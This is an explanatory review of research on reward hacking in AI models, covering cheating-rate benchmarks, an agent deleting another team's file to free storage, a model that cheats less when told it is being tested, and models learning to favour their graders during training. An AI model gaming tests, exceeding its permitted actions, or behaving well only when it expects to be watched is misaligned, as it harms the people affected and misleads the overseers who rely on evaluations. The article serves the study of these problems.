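| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse. The differences among the best models are small. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, so a rate of 4.1 percent could come from consistent cheating in one scenario or occasional cheating in many.

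The benchmark also treats more than fooling a scorer as reward hacking. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Gray Swan counts crossing this kind of boundary as reward hacking, while a benchmark like Countdown-Code might not.

The low hacking rates of some of the newest models count against the idea that more capable models inevitably hack more. They don't show that capability prevents hacking, because developers also work to reduce it. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained an Opus-class model on many production environments that were vulnerable to hacks, and it learned to hack them. They consider this a plausible picture of a real training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect hacking.

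### Whether fewer visible hacks mean less pursuit of the score

A model can have a low hack rate because it avoids cheating in general, or because it has learned to avoid cheating when it is likely to be noticed. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate on the tracker, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs. In one of the benchmark's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

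Suppose the line has the same effect as recognizing a test without being told. If Fable 5.2 recognized 80 percent of tests, a benchmark would measure a hack rate of about 12 percent, although the rate in situations the model didn't recognize as tests would be 34 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test items out of training data by keeping them private, which stops models from memorizing the answers but not from recognizing that a scenario looks like a test. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and the comparison covers a single, rather artificial environment.

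Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing a model during training for the hacks a monitor detects can teach it to hack in ways the monitor misses.

In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure the pursuit of reward more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, explains the method. The researchers took versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check. They then trained each version on invented documents about the preferences of its grader and of another party, such as users or the law. For example, graders in the documents might prefer short answers and users long ones. A model that then writes shorter answers is giving the grader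 more weight. The study found that models moved toward pleasing the grader as the reinforcement learning for capabilities went on.

That finding is compatible with the low hack rates on the tracker. If graders penalize obvious cheating, a model that optimizes for their approval will avoid it, at least where it predicts they will check. A hack rate can't distinguish such a model from one that simply aims to do the task.

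But the finding may not hold for all models. When vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too different, or the effect may be less general than the original study suggests. One attempted replication, done during a training course, isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain such differences.

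For now, a low hack rate is reasonable evidence of how a model will behave on similar tasks under similar supervision, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave when the context suggests that nobody is checking.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate size

The wording of a prompt can change a hack rate more than the choice of model does. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. The model may have read the first prompt as permission to use any available tool, in which case the 100 percent rate is weak evidence of its willingness to cheat.

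In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent with the ordinary prompt to 8.5 percent with the strictest, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure. But for four models, a stricter prompt increased cheating, so a ranking of models could change with the prompt. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating by all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks.

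Exploit rates also depend on the test environment. When Thaman restricted access to files, checked each step and protected the grader, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed. An early or poorly protected test can produce a very high rate of hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one benchmark.

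Some comparisons change both the model and the software it runs in. In SpecBench, GPT-5.2-Codex ran in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the other six models in a third program, OpenCode. The best search strategy for Codex was the worst one for OpenCode, so part of any difference between the models may be due to the software.

*EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, similarly concludes that models' results on safety tests in general are difficult to compare across studies because organizations use different procedures, judges and numbers of attempts. It also considers the relationship between capability and safety poorly understood and recommends reporting the two separately.

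Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous. The DeepSeek models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process each token. A 671-billion-parameter model of this kind may do less computation per token than a smaller model that uses all its parameters.

OpenAI's standard and "mini" versions allow the closest thing to a size comparison among these closed models, if the mini versions are indeed smaller. In the Reward Hacking Benchmark, o3-mini had a lower exploit rate than o3 (7.1 versus 11.8 percent), but in the planted-exploit games, GPT-5.4-mini had a slightly higher rate than GPT-5.4 (10.0 versus 8.5 percent). OpenAI may also have trained the versions differently, so these differences may not be due to size.
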